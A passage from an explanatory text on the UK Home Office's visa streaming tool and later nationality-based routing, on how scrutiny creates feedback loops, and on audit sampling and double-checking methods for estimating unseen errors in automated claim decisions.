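The visa program replaced an earlier "streaming tool" that became a test of whether officials may decide how closely to examine an application based on its source. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced the tool in 2015. The tool scored each application on facts such as nationality, age and travel history, and rated it red, amber or green.

Officials maintained that the rating did not decide the outcome. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, a report by the independent inspectorate for borders and immigration, contains some evidence for and against this claim. In 2019, officials granted 99.5% of green applications for African visitor visas and 55% of red ones, so a red rating did not mean certain refusal. These rates can't show how much of the difference the rating caused, because red applications may have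 been weaker. But officials needed a manager's approval to grant a red application or to refuse a green one with nothing recorded against it, so following the rating was less work than departing from it. A manager later told Neal's inspectors that "red was refuse and green was issue" under the old system.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal group Foxglove. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by the charity's barristers at Monckton Chambers, sets out its arguments. The charity argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination, that the rating encouraged officials to confirm it, and that the tool created a feedback loop in which more refusals kept a nationality on the list of suspect ones and being on the list led to more refusals.

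Such a loop can arise even if applicants from two countries are equally risky. Suppose 10% of applicants from each country don't meet the requirements, and that close scrutiny detects 80% of them while light scrutiny detects 20%. If officials look closely at only one country's applicants, they will refuse 8% of them and 2% of the others. That country then looks four times as risky in the records, which seems to justify looking closely at its applicants again next year.

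UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the government agreed to stop using the tool before a judge could rule on it. The case therefore set no precedent on whether such rules are lawful. The Home Office rejected Foxglove's description of the system as "speedy boarding for white people", according to BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*.

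The interim system used only facts such as employment and previous travel, but in October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities for closer examination. It did so under a ministerial authorization, which British law accepts as permission for this kind of discrimination. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) requires statistical support and an equality assessment for any risk profile that uses nationality, and bars officials from treating the routing as a reason to refuse an application.

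### Whether people can challenge the rule

Neal's inspectors could examine these profiles because they are written down. They found that 13 of 45 were past their review dates. Five of the ten equality assessments they sampled cited Wikipedia for statistics. One profile sent a broad group of applicants of one nationality to senior officials because about 6% of similar people had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The inspectors thought the profile should have been narrower, since it would delay many people who posed no such risk.

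A written rule can be challenged in principle, but the applicants themselves can't make these objections because the profiles are secret. In a 2020 ICIBI statement, David Bolt, then chief inspector, accepted that "unscrupulous parties" might exploit greater openness. But Tuckett (2026) warns in *An inspection of overstayers* that secrecy makes some mistrust inevitable. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the system routed 21.2% of visitor applications as complex, which affected how closely officials examined them.

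A confidence threshold is not defined by group, but it can also burden some groups more than others, as with the Swahili requests that needed review more often than English ones. For the insurer, the table shows what share of the claims that the model would have decided correctly was held up for review.

| Source | Photograph rule | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Web forms | 0% | 6.6% |
| Scans | 0% | 10% |
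| Photographs | 100% | 14.3% |

The threshold spreads unnecessary delays much more evenly than the photograph rule, which puts the whole burden on people without a computer if they mostly send photographs. Review can also benefit people by correcting a wrongful refusal, so the insurer should count those corrections as well as the delays.

Unequal treatment is harder to notice when it comes from a confidence threshold than from a written rule. A claimant delayed by the photograph rule can object to the stated reason, but one who learns only that the model's confidence was 0.93 has nothing comparable to dispute. Someone has to record each claimant's group and compare rates across groups to discover the pattern. The legal position may also differ. Neal explains that British law almost always forbids treating people worse because of their nationality unless an exemption applies, but allows a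 neutral practice that disadvantages a group if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A threshold would probably count as a neutral practice, so its operator could defend unequal results as proportionate, whereas a written nationality rule would need an exemption.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Under either policy, reviewers' daily figures can stay the same while errors increase among the claims they never see, as happened with the blurred scans. Reviewing more of the same kinds of claims won't reveal these errors, because an unchecked claim provides no evidence about whether the model was right.

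An audit sample solves this by giving every claim a known chance of being checked. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) sets out the statistics for AI systems that grade text, and the same method works here. Each error found counts as one divided by the claim's chance of selection. If the insurer reviews every photograph and one in 100 other claims, an error in a photograph counts once and an error elsewhere counts 100 times. Over 30 days, auditors would check 2,700 of the other claims and find about 102 errors, which implies about 10,200 errors among all the other claims, or 340 a day. The calculation fails for claims with no chance of selection because it would require dividing by zero.

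Kim also shows how the model's own scores can reduce the number of human checks. Suppose a purely human sample would need m checks for the desired precision. If the model has scored N inputs, and R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and what the scores predict, the number needed falls to

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/m − R²).

With m = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, 65 human checks are enough. The insurer would save much less, because whether a claim is above or below its confidence threshold predicts individual errors poorly, with an R² of about 0.08. An audit that needed 384 checks would still need about 355.

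This method treats the human's answer as correct, an assumption the two experiments make hard to accept. If auditors overlook half the errors, the estimate will be half the true number. A second, independent check can reveal part of this undercount. Suppose one auditor finds 30 errors, and another checks the same claims and finds 20, including 15 of the 30. The second auditor caught half of the first auditor's errors, so 20 is probably about half of the total, or about 40 errors in all. The true number may be higher, since both auditors are likely to overlook the same difficult errors.

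Random checks can also break the feedback loop in the visa example, provided officials examine the sampled applicants from both countries equally closely. They would then refuse about 8% of the sampled applicants from each country, and the apparent difference in risk would disappear. The Home Office's 2023 guidance requires a similar monthly check on people who received visas. Staff should take a random sample of at least 10% and check whether they complied with their visa terms, preferably using departure records.

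But Tuckett found that those records miss some departures and that the Home Office could not rely on them to set its risk profiles. The profiles are based instead on asylum claims by visa holders and on refusals for false statements or documents. Refusals depend partly on how closely officials looked, so some of the old feedback loop may remain. Checking visa holders also cannot show whether the applicants officials refused would have gone home on time.
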